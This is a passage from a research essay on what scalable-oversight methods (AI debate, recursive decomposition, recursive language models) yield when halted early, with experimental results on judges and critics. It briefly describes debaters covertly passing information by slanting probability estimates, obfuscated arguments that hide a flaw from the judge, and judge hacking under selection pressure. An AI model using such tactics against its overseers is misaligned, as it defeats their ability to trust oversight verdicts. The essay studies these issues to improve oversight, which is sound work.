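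Bob's abort ends the debate early and still produces a verdict, because it directs the judge to the step that matters. If an overseer halts the debate before Bob aborts, there is no verdict yet. When a review is stopped after 40 of 100 studies, for example, the overseer can at most keep the first 40 decisions as work that Bob found no fault with. Once the system is in use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would trust Alice's output as long as Bob does not abort. Applying that rule to a halted debate would be a mistake, because Bob cannot object to steps that Alice has not yet written.

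Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that a judge can settle a dispute over a computation with a million logic gates by reading about 23 bits. However, one debater, Alice, first has to write out the value of every gate, which takes nearly all of the protocol's running time. Both sides know the length of the debate in advance, so the protocol is a contract algorithm. If the debate is halted while Alice is writing, the judge has nothing to decide. Once her opponent, Bob, has objected, only a tiny check remains.

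Stopping a debate early also limits how much information a debater can pass on about unrelated matters. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show that a debater can do this by slanting its probability estimates slightly while staying within the judge's tolerance. The total information passed on can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Obfuscated arguments

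Writing out a full argument takes a lot of work, so recursive debate expands only the branch of the decomposition tree that the debaters dispute. This allows obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters may know that there is a flaw somewhere but neither can find it with a realistic amount of computation.

Suppose, for example, that Alice claims a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test tells both debaters that the number is not prime, but no known fast method finds its factors. Alice splits the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false, but Bob cannot tell which. If he guesses a range and Alice splits it into ten again, he has a one in a thousand chance of having chosen the range with the factor at every step after three guesses. A judge who sees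 Bob fail to find the flaw cannot tell Alice's argument from a sound one.

Letting such a debate run to its planned end does not help, because lack of time does not cause the problem. The problem first came up in experiments with human debaters, so it is not just theoretical.

### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, still splits the claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, now only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim where Bob's estimate looks wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the last round, a human judges the remaining subclaim.

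In the prime number example, Bob can say that the number is certainly not prime and that each range is 90% likely to contain no factor. These estimates are consistent, because exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. Alice knows no more than Bob about which range it is, so she cannot show that any estimate is far off and earns very little.

This protection for Bob can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and 50 of them do. Bob can insist that exactly one of the 50 is wrong without saying which. The claim then fails, yet Bob's estimate for each paper is only 2 percentage points off. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the answer to each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. In the example with 50 supporting papers, ρ is 50. If two-thirds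 of the papers support the claim, overturning the majority requires changing the answers for a quarter of the supporting papers, so ρ is 4.

If Alice has a stable argument and can answer all its subclaims, she can guarantee herself a minimum score against any Bob by being honest. If Alice is dishonest, Bob can keep her average score low with computation comparable to hers, even when the argument is unstable. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability because an error in the earlier definition had invalidated the main theorem.

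The scoring makes this protocol poorly suited to early halting. Human judgement enters only in the last round, and the earlier rounds check only whether Bob's estimates are consistent with each other. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round so that later rewards outweigh earlier losses. With ρ = 4 and three levels of decomposition, the opening reward is at most 1/256, and the four rounds that follow carry rewards of up to 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

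Suppose Alice is honest about a true claim, and Bob gives it and all its true subclaims a probability of 0. Bob's estimates are consistent, so Alice scores 0 until the last round, when the human's answer earns her a reward of 1. If the debate stops just before that round, Alice gets 0, which is less than the 1/256 that an honest Bob would have conceded. Developers who trained on halted debates would therefore reward Bob for lying.

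### Repeating short runs

A newer protocol for the same class of questions works better when halted early. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob checks whether the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. If it is, Alice loses immediately. The prime number argument fails this check if the limit is 4, because a single false range out of ten overturns it. If the argument passes, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the process repeats. After d levels, a human judges the one remaining subclaim.

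Bob never needs to know which subclaim is false. If Alice's original answer is wrong, each run catches it with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever Alice does. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1 in 64. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses a run, so a single loss settles the matter. The chance of catching a wrong answer within m runs is at least

1 − (1 − 1/64)^m,

which is 15% after 10 runs, 63% after 64 and 90% after 147.

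Li and colleagues present repetition as necessary for high confidence, but it also makes the protocol easy to interrupt. A halt wastes at most one short run. The overseer can tell from the number of completed runs how strong the check has been, but that number does not directly give the probability that the answer is right. If half of Alice's answers are wrong to begin with, up to 27% of those that survive 64 runs could still be wrong.

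Other methods could not be much faster. Li and colleagues prove that, when every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right at least 90% of the time needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d human judgements, or 52 in this example. The proof assumes that protocols can only query human judgement as a black box. Both this bound and the protocol's guarantee assume that the human judgements are correct.

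### Does "no answer" count as useful?

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, wrote one for an AI research agent trained with prover-estimator debate. They say that the protocol returns no answer when stability fails, which makes it safe for all questions but useful only for stable ones. They concede that the protocol is "not very useful" if a large share of the relevant questions are unstable, and they had no evidence yet on how large that share is. Mathematical proofs are an obvious problem because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the debaters for machine-checkable proofs instead.

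The usefulness of getting no answer depends on what the overseer can do next. Buhl and colleagues describe an agent that works in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a research paper, which the developers use only if it passes a series of debates. If the debates give no answer, the developers lose some computation and about a day. But getting no answer doesn't help a traveller who has to book a flight today.

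A debate that ends without an answer must also not count as a "no". Prover-estimator debate cannot distinguish unstable arguments for true claims from unstable arguments for false ones, so it rejects both, and a rejection is not evidence that the claim is false.

An overseer could extend the rule to halts by returning no answer whenever a debate stops before its last round. That would be safe under the same conditions, but frequent early halts would leave most questions unanswered. The overseer should also record why it returned no answer, because a halted debate can resume when there is more time, while an unstable argument will fail again unless Alice finds a better one.

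## In experiments, how much do later turns of a debate add?

Most experiments on debate length compare debates planned to be short with debates planned to be long. Halting a long debate early is different, because debaters who expect more turns may be saving their best arguments, and the last claim may go unanswered. Results from planned short debates may therefore make halting look safer than it is.

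The experiment closest to a real cut-off is by Elasky and colleagues, who had judges assess the same answers twice, once with the whole debate and once with only the critic's opening statement. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment compared judging a solution alone, with a critique, and with a critique and a rebuttal. Its instructions to critics did not mention whether a rebuttal would follow, so a debate planned to end with the critique should look much like a longer one cut off there. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares judges' answers only before and after complete debates, so it does not measure the effect of halting partway.

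### With and without rebuttals

In the debates run by Elasky and colleagues, a strong model called the proposer answers a problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. The two then argue in further speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 set, all with known solutions. The baseline was consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer with no critic.

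Each judge's score was its macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and wrong answers, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. For three of the five pairs of models, debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy. For the other two, the change was too small to distinguish from zero. A simpler prompt for the judge cut one of the gains from 14 points to 7, because the judge then did better without a critic.

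The same data show how often each judge was wrong after seeing the answer alone, the answer with the critique, and the full debate. This gives a rough performance profile for each pair.

| Debater and judge | Task | Errors, answer only | Errors, answer and critique | Errors, full debate | Verdicts unchanged by rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 24.2% | 9.2% | 8.3% | 99.2% |
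| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 37.0% | 20.0% | 19.3% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 21.7% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 96.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 16.7% | 18.0% | 16.9% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 25.1% | 22.6% | 22.4% | 86.6% |

For the first three pairs, the critique lowers the error rate by 10 to 17 percentage points, and the rebuttals then change it by less than one point. The logic results come from only 120 puzzles, so a single verdict changes the error rate by 0.8 points, and a small benefit from rebuttals could easily go unnoticed.

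Average accuracy can stay about the same even when many verdicts change. In the last row, the rebuttals changed 132 of 988 verdicts, 104 of them from rejecting an answer to accepting it. Wrong acceptances rose from 11.1% to 14.9% of all cases, while wrong rejections fell from 11.4% to 7.5%. Halting after the critique would have left this judge about as accurate but stricter, which is safer if a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one.

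Rebuttals can also turn a right verdict into a wrong one. In some debates with the Qwen3.5-35B judge, the proposer and critic agreed that a program was correct, and the judge accepted it after the opening but rejected it after the full debate. Elasky and colleagues read a sample of these debates and found that the judge tended to invent a failing input, often making arithmetic mistakes. The judge was instructed to verify programs independently, which may have encouraged this.

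### What makes a critique useful

The pairs that gained were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them. In all five pairs, the strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so this alone was not enough to produce a gain.

One programming task asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program treated any total from n up to a maximum as possible, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge re-ran the examples from the problem statement and accepted the program. After a critic pointed out the lower bound, the judge tried its own case, with three nodes and a total of 3. It rejected the program because the smallest possible total for three nodes is 5.

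In a gpt-oss debate, the critic also raised the right objection, pointing out in its last speech that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge replied with a table of checks that listed a special case for zero, which did not exist in the code, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. The full debate did not help because the judge never checked the relevant line of code.

Elasky and colleagues had an AI reviewer read transcripts and note whether the judge had done its own checking. When the gpt-oss judge was right, it had done its own checking 67–82% of the time without a critic but only 16–31% of the time with one. The Qwen3-4B judge also checked less with a critic. The judges in the three successful pairs checked at least 78% of the time in every format. No human verified the reviewer's labels, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the exact rates.

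### Rebuttals under selection pressure

A judge may do well on ordinary answers and still fail when a model is trained to get high scores from it. Arcadia Alignment simulated this pressure without training a model. For each question, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model estimated the probability that each solution was correct. Arcadia Alignment then worked out which solution would win if the proposer kept the highest-scoring of N attempts, where a larger N means stronger pressure toward high scores. It measured how often the winning solution was correct, rather than how often the judge was right.

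The method costs about $500 per question, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions. These were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F to be proved in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The proposer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got each question right between 5% and 60% of the time.

With no critic, stronger selection led to judge hacking and lower accuracy on the programming problems, but selection raised accuracy on the logic puzzles by about 20 points. Adding a critique reduced judge hacking on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. Continuing to a rebuttal, rather than halting after the critique, raised accuracy further on the programming problems and logic puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where the judge's approval rose.

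The harm on Lean may come from the proposer's instructions, which forbade it from conceding that its proof was wrong. The judge had to predict, only by reading a proof, whether it would pass the checker, and a confident defence of a faulty proof may have persuaded it. In practice, an overseer with a Lean proof would run the checker.

Longer debates also use more computation, so Arcadia Alignment tested whether that alone explained the gains. It gave proposers with no critic a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on the programming problems and logic puzzles. On the Lean proofs, the extra thinking did better than debate, so an overseer with spare time on such proofs should let the proposer think longer.

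The critics in this experiment could not reason privately before writing. They often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them one by one before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. Critics that can think first might write more useful critiques and make the rebuttal less necessary, or they might find better ways to attack correct solutions.

### What a complete debate does to the judge

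To see the effect of halting before a debate starts, we can compare a judge's own answer with its answer after a full debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* measures both. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about unfamiliar science and technology, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Consultancy did not help them, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

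AI judges gave mixed results. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers controlled for prior beliefs by giving half of the judges a true general belief about the topic and half a false one, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. An asterisk marks statistically significant changes.

| Judge | Own knowledge: before and after debate | Assigned beliefs: before and after debate |
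|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

A much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% when relying on its own knowledge, which is about what guessing would give.

Controlling for beliefs changes which models appear to benefit. GPT-5.2's gain almost disappears, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which showed no gain without the control, improve by 7 and 10 points. Debate also affected judges in opposite ways. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 91% to 93% when it started with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% when it started with a false one, so debate mostly reinforced what it already believed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved from 4% to 20% when it started with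 a false belief. An overseer with a judge like Claude Sonnet 4 would lose little by halting before the debate begins, but one with human judges would lose most of the benefit.

### Debates measured after every round

In some systems called multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, with no separate judge. Because the models give an answer in every round, researchers can see what the debate would have produced if halted there. In a pilot with 50 graduate-level science questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that most of the improvement in the majority answer came between the first and fourth rounds.

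Agreement can grow much faster than accuracy. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) studied a panel of AI judges that discussed their verdicts. Excluding the judge whose replies failed most often, the other six were unanimous in 55% of cases before discussion and 95% after one round. Accuracy barely changed, and wrong decisions became unanimous too. About 80% of the increase in agreement also appeared when judges reconsidered without seeing anyone else's verdict. An overseer who halts after one round should therefore not treat unanimity as evidence that the panel is right.

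*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compares debates of different lengths for judging whether a model's output is unsafe. Kappa, which measures agreement with reference labels corrected for chance agreement, was 0.57 without debate, 0.70 with one round and 0.73 with three, then fell slightly with four and five. The first round gave most of the improvement seen at three rounds.

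### Why the results differ

The strength of the judge explains part of the disagreement. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14 points to 3. The stronger judge scored higher than the weaker one without a critic, but about the same with debate. A weaker judge has more to gain from extra turns, and Kenton and colleagues found that rebuttals helped more when they weakened the judge in debate training. But a judge may also be too weak to use the extra turns, as with the Qwen3-4B judge, which changed many verdicts without becoming more accurate.

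The value of later turns also depends on whether the critic can agree that a solution is correct. In the debates of Elasky and colleagues, the critic could agree, so it often didn't attack correct answers. Arcadia Alignment required its critics to argue that every solution was wrong. After the critique, the judge had heard an attack on every solution and a defence of none, which left more for the rebuttal to answer. The selection of high-scoring solutions probably adds to this difference. Even if rebuttals change few verdicts overall, they may expose the few wrong solutions that appeal most to the judge, which selection tends to pick.

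Earlier studies mostly hid information from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human debaters argued about a story that the judge had not read, so each round could reveal new quotations. Judges chose when to stop, incurred a small penalty for each extra round, and were right 84% of the time after an average of 2.7 rounds. In 25% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round, and in 8%, immediately after changing sides. These shares come from only about two dozen wrong verdicts and do not show how often judges who stopped early were right, so we cannot use them to estimate how much another round would have helped.

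Later turns do not always help, even when information is hidden from the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories with AI debaters and ran debates of up to six rounds. AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. With more rounds, GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed at about the same level. The honest debater often chose poor quotations, which may have given the dishonest debater more chances to persuade the judge. The standard instructions told debaters that more rounds would follow, so the short debates probably resembled long ones stopped early.

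### A halt after the first critique

For programming and logic problems, where the judge can see everything it needs, an overseer can expect to keep almost all the benefit of a debate by stopping after the first critique, provided the critic is better than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. In Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairs, judging with only the critique cost between a quarter and half as much as a full debate, excluding the cost of producing the answer.

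The overseer could use the resources saved for more critiques. A follow-up to the Arcadia Alignment experiment found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while searching for the most damaging critique added little in most settings. Separate critiques also suit an uncertain deadline better than one long exchange, because the judge can use however many have arrived. Critics should be free to agree with the answer, so that a halt does not leave the judge with an unanswered attack on every correct solution.

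The overseer should expect less from a debate halted early when the judge depends on the debaters for evidence. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the first, and another whenever the judge changes sides. If an outside halt prevents this, the overseer should treat a verdict that has just changed as provisional.

These expectations apply to debaters that have not learned to plan around a known number of turns. No published experiment seems to have trained debaters on debates of a fixed length and then stopped them early without warning. The first critique from such debaters might be less useful than it was in the experiments above.

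Before relying on early critiques, an overseer can test the judge and critic on a small set of problems with known answers. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal recommend measuring whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge alone, then reading some short debates to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. If either test fails, they think more rebuttals are unlikely to help.

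## What is left when a recursive decomposition is cut off?

When a debate is halted, the judge at least has a transcript to read. A halted decomposition tree can have some branches finished, some half-finished and others not started. Whether the overseer can use the partial tree depends on the order in which the work was done and on how the parts combine.

The idealised version of such a tree is HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person has a question-answering machine that gives exactly the answer the same person would give with access to the same machine. Every subquestion therefore goes to a copy of the person, who can consult further copies without limit. Nobody can run this, so any real version has a budget or a depth limit, and the copies at the edge of the tree have to answer without help. A halt moves that edge closer to the original question at the root.

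In a 2018 talk, the non-profit Ought described a version for real people, as part of its work on factored cognition, which asks whether people can break complex thinking into small, self-contained pieces. Each person gets one question and perhaps 15 minutes, sees nothing else of the problem, and can divide a budget among subquestions. Ought expected the root answer to improve as the tree grew, but it had no measurements yet. It also described a case where a person first asks which approach to take and then asks for the result of that approach. With a bigger budget for the first question, the approach "can change radically", and subanswers from the old approach may become useless.

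Later experiments with human participants gave some evidence that depth helps. Ought (2020) reported that people who saw only a claim did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones, and that they did better when they evaluated one or two levels of supporting arguments. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method brittle even for the arguments Ought used, which had one to five steps.

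### Depth-first or level by level

Suppose every question splits into two, for three levels. The tree has eight leaves, which are questions that someone answers directly, and seven steps that combine two answers into one. Working depth-first means finishing one branch before starting the next. If the work stops halfway through, one half of the root question has a detailed answer and the other half has none.

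The alternative is to answer the root directly, then split it once and combine the answers, then build a two-level tree, and so on. Every pass ends with a complete answer. With b branches per node, each tree is at least b times as large as the one before, so all the passes together take at most

1 + 1/b + 1/b² + … = b/(b − 1)

times as much work as the deepest pass alone. The factor is 2 for two branches and 1.25 for five.

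An overseer can also update the tree continuously, by splitting one question at a time and recomputing every answer between that question and the root. In this table, each direct answer and each combining step counts as one call, and splitting is not counted.

| Order of work | Halt after 7 calls | Halt after 14 calls | Halt after 20 calls | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first | one half finished, no overall answer | both halves finished, no overall answer | final answer | 15 calls |
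| Level by level | one-level answer | two-level answer | two-level answer | 26 calls |
| Updating after every split | one-level answer | two-level answer | two-level answer with one branch a level deeper | 32 calls |

Depth-first order is the most efficient for an overseer who knows there will be time to finish. But it is a contract algorithm, so if it is halted even one call before the end, it has no answer to the root question.

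With more branches, repeating earlier passes adds relatively less work, but the tree grows by a larger factor from one pass to the next. With two branches, going level by level is close to the doubling schedule, and in the worst case a halt leaves a tree about a quarter of the size that could have been built in the same time. With ten branches, the tree is about an eleventh of that size.

Recursive book summarisation, an older system, has the same problem. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues had models summarise passages, then summarise the summaries, up to the whole book. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) describes the result as a tree read from the top down. But the system builds the tree from the bottom up, so an early halt leaves summaries of passages and none of the whole book. Working level by level does not solve this, because a model can't directly summarise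 a book that doesn't fit in its context window.

### Parts that add up and parts that reverse the answer

Some questions have parts that add up, so an overseer could report a half-finished sum as a range. Ought's talk gives the example of a rough estimate built from upper and lower bounds on its components. If a component is missing, the overseer can give it very wide bounds and still have an estimate.

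Scaling up from the finished parts is riskier. An overseer adding up the expenses of twelve departments might have finished four when the halt comes. Multiplying their total by three gives the right answer on average if the four were chosen at random, but one that is too low if the overseer started with the smallest departments.

For other questions, one missing part can reverse the answer. Suppose a contract has 20 clauses, and there is an even chance that exactly one of them is harmful. If the system has checked 15 and correctly found them harmless, the chance of a harmful clause has fallen from 50% to 20%. That is useful to know, but it doesn't make the contract safe to sign. If the system finds the harmful clause on the third check, the overseer can stop there.

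Search problems have the same asymmetry. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) trained a small language model on logic puzzles that ask whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. The model sets one value and passes the simplified puzzle to a fresh copy of itself. If the copy reports failure, the model tries the opposite value. One successful branch proves that the answer is "yes", but "no" requires every branch to fail. If the system is halted before any branch succeeds, it should report that it has not found a solution yet. A system that has to answer yes or no would wrongly report an unfinished search as a "no".

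### When an extra level does harm

Splitting a question makes its parts easier but also adds more places to go wrong. Suppose each question splits into two, combining two answers works 95% of the time, and the root answer is right only if every step is right. The leaves get easier with depth, so direct answers are right 60% of the time with no splitting and 80%, 95% and 97% of the time after one, two and three levels. If errors are independent, a tree with d levels is right with probability

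(leaf accuracy)^(2^d) × 0.95^(2^d − 1).

The "One attempt" column gives the result. The other columns show three ways to reduce errors: voting among three complete trees, voting among three attempts at every step, and checking every step once. The checker catches 80% of wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and allows one retry.

| Levels | Leaf accuracy | One attempt | Three trees, majority vote | Three attempts per step, majority vote | Check and retry at every step |
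|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 65% | 65% | 79% |
| 1 | 80% | 61% | 66% | 80% | 85% |
| 2 | 95% | 70% | 78% | 95% | 92% |
| 3 | 97% | 55% | 57% | 93% | 87% |

With one attempt, the first level barely helps, the second helps a lot, and the third does enough harm to outweigh both gains. An overseer who always uses the latest answer is better off if the process halts before the third level finishes.

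Voting at every step takes the same number of calls as voting among three trees, but it works much better because it removes mistakes before they spread. It also makes an extra level much less harmful, though the third level still doesn't help. Splitting a leaf replaces its accuracy with 0.95 × (accuracy of the new leaves)². The leaves at the second level are already right 95% of the time, so even perfect answers below them would only match that. In a tree like this, splitting a question doesn't help if a model can already answer it as reliably as it can combine the parts.

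The example overstates the harm from wrong subanswers, because a small error in a sum may not matter and a parent may notice an absurd subanswer. Real voting would also help less than it does in the table, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, as Iyengar found with AI judges.

Measurements on current models suggest that splitting a question does little by itself to improve accuracy. *Recursive Agentic Reasoning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using extra computation on five benchmarks and three models. Splitting a question once and solving the parts in order raised accuracy by an average of 0.94 percentage points, ranging from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of 4. Voting among five complete answers raised it by 5.98 points. Much of the gain from voting seems to come from cases where one run used up its budget and returned nothing, since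 another of the five attempts often returned an answer. The comparison did not include voting on each subanswer.

Checking inside the tree has had better results. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, trained one model to split tasks, solve them and score the results. Before the model hands a subtask to a copy of itself, it writes a list of weighted success criteria, so it cannot adjust them to fit the result. In use, a depth-first search tries several solutions to a subtask and passes on the highest-scoring one. This raised success on one benchmark, TextWorld-Sync, by 2.43 points. The criteria helped little unless they were first trained against verified outcomes.

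An overseer could use the scores to decide which finished branches to trust after a halt. But Lyu and colleagues give an unfinished subtask a score of zero, because grading incomplete work would add noise. Training with this rule does not reward usable partial results, so an overseer who expects halts would need to reward those results separately.

### Recursive language models

Much of the recent evidence on depth comes from recursive language models, which call themselves on parts of their input. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a design that stores a long input in a programming environment instead of the model's prompt. The model writes code that examines pieces of the input and sends them to other models. At depth 0 it can run code but not call other models. At depth 1 it can call ordinary models, and from depth 2 those models can call models too.

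A run ends when the model marks an answer as final. If the run is halted earlier, the environment may contain many intermediate results but no answer. The table gives scores out of 100 for complete runs with different depth limits.

| Task | GPT-5, depths 0, 1, 2, 3 | Qwen3-Coder, depths 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about large code repositories | 58, 62, 66, 58 | 66, 56, 54, 44 |
| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 88, 91, 92, 92 | 46, 45, 68, 69 |
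| OOLONG: label nearly every line and combine the labels | 36, 56, 57, 58 | 44, 48, 26, 32 |
| OOLONG-Pairs: compare pairs of lines | 44, 58, 66, 76 | 17, 23, 19, 21 |

GPT-5, which passed its subquestions to the smaller GPT-5-mini, gained most from the first level of recursion on OOLONG. On OOLONG-Pairs, where the work grows with the square of the input length, every further level helped. Qwen3-Coder did worse at depth 3 than at depth 1 on three of the four tasks but much better on the fourth, the research questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute its losses to coding errors, which deeper recursion also introduces into the sub-calls. The two OOLONG tasks have only 50 and 20 questions, so small differences on them mean little.

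Daren Wang's *Think, But Don't Overthink* (March 2026) repeated part of this work with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Each result comes from a single run of 20 questions.

| Model and task | No recursion set-up | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6% | 60% | 55% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, finding a hidden number | 100% | 85% | 70% |
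| Kimi K2, finding a hidden number | 100% | 90% | 90% |

Some of DeepSeek's rise from 0% to 42.1% may come from formatting rather than better reasoning, because according to Wang's appendix, the model in the 0% run had found the answers but written them in the wrong format. For the hidden numbers, DeepSeek's average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 at depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2. Its fall from 100% to 70% is unlikely to be chance, but the results at depths 1 and 2 differ by only three questions.

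In one run at greater depth, DeepSeek ignored the text and listed the "magic numbers" of nuclear physics. In another, it spent more than 12 minutes on a question about which of two labels was more common, printing long derivations instead of the short answer. Wang found that models kept making new calls to verify answers they had already extracted. Halting such a run early would lose little if the system saved its first answer, but the standard design returns only a final one.

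Training can remove many of these problems. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (November 2026), Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained RLM-27B to work as a recursive language model at depth 1. After training, the share of its runs that reached the 40-turn limit fell from 32.9% to 1.1%, and the average run fell from 18.4 turns to 6.5. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 46.1 to 58.5.

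They also tested deeper recursion on chains of four tasks, in which the model had to solve each task to see the next. They chose tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time individually, which would give about 90% for all four if the attempts were independent. When the model worked through them in one growing transcript, it solved all four only 55.2% of the time. Telling it to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy lowered the success rate to 47.2%, but training it to do so raised the rate to 77.5%. The same recursion training lowered the original model's success rate from 19.3% to 9.9%, so the benefit depended on the model already being good at the individual tasks. Wang's models had no training in recursion, which may explain part of their decline.

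A model can't work through chains like this level by level, because the later tasks stay hidden until it solves the earlier ones. Halting it after two of the four tasks leaves two confirmed answers and nothing on the other two.

### What shallow recursion can do in theory

Stopping at a shallow level also limits which problems a tree can solve at all. Yang, Srebro and Li proved bounds for a model that can see at most S tokens at once:

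- **Without recursion**, it can solve problems that need about S steps of computation, and none that need much more than S² steps.
- **With a fixed number of levels**, it can solve any problem that needs about S units of memory. A single model that regularly summarises its own notes can do the same, and no way of managing a single context does better.
- **With unlimited depth**, it can solve problems whose number of steps is exponential in S.

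A fixed, shallow depth limit therefore gives no advantage in principle over good note-taking. These results assume a model that makes no mistakes, and the depth required can be exponential in S. If 5% of combining steps went wrong, as in the example above, a tree that deep would almost certainly contain an error. Greater depth lets a tree solve more problems in principle, but unreliable steps can prevent this in practice.

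Their model is also a contract algorithm. It pauses each parent until the child returns an answer, and it produces no result until the root returns one.

### Designing a tree for a halt

The simplest precaution is to have every copy answer its question directly before splitting it. In the three-level tree, this adds seven direct answers to a 15-call run, and the overseer can use them wherever a branch is missing. In iterated amplification, the assistant X can supply these answers, but Christiano and colleagues note that they are often useless early in training. The overseer should also keep earlier root answers, because the latest one may be worse.

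The tree also needs a record of unresolved subquestions. "No harmful clause found" reads the same whether the system has checked 15 clauses or all 20. Each combining step should therefore pass up its answer with a list of the parts that are missing or rest on a provisional answer. The overseer can then decide whether a missing part could reverse the conclusion.

If time is short, it makes sense to split the most uncertain question first. ADaPT, an existing method, similarly splits a subtask only when the model fails at it. Suppose a root question has two parts, and direct answers to them are right 95% and 60% of the time. If each combining step is right 95% of the time, the overall accuracy is 54%. Splitting the weaker part into two questions that the model gets right 90% of the time raises the total to 69%. Splitting the stronger part into two questions with 97% accuracy lowers it to 51%.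 When the answer is a sum, it is usually best to split the part with the widest range, because it contributes most to the uncertainty of the total.

This order depends on the model reporting low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. If it gives a wrong answer with high confidence, the overseer may never split that question. In its talk, Ought warned that such errors could cascade through a tree even at a fairly low rate, and it had struggled to make useful predictions in its own project on predicting people's considered judgements. An overseer could use part of the budget to split a few randomly chosen questions that the model answered confidently, to see how often the answers change.

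The combining steps may also need training on incomplete trees. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) studied a related problem in models that repeat the same internal layers instead of calling copies of themselves. Cutting short a model trained at one fixed depth made the extra depth look about twice as useful as it was, partly because the model's output stage had never been trained on the intermediate states. After 1,000 further training steps at varied depths, this mismatch accounted for 5.1% of the performance gap, down from 29.9%. No published study seems to have tried the same with trees of model calls, but a natural start would be to train parents on missing and provisional subanswers.

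## Is each checkpoint of a training run better than the one before?

Iterated amplification uses decomposition trees only to produce training data for the assistant X and then discards them, so halting training leaves a checkpoint of X. Using the latest checkpoint makes sense only if it is at least as good as the earlier ones, but in many published training runs it was worse than an earlier one.

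### One round of the loop

In the version that Christiano and colleagues built in 2018, four processes run at the same time:

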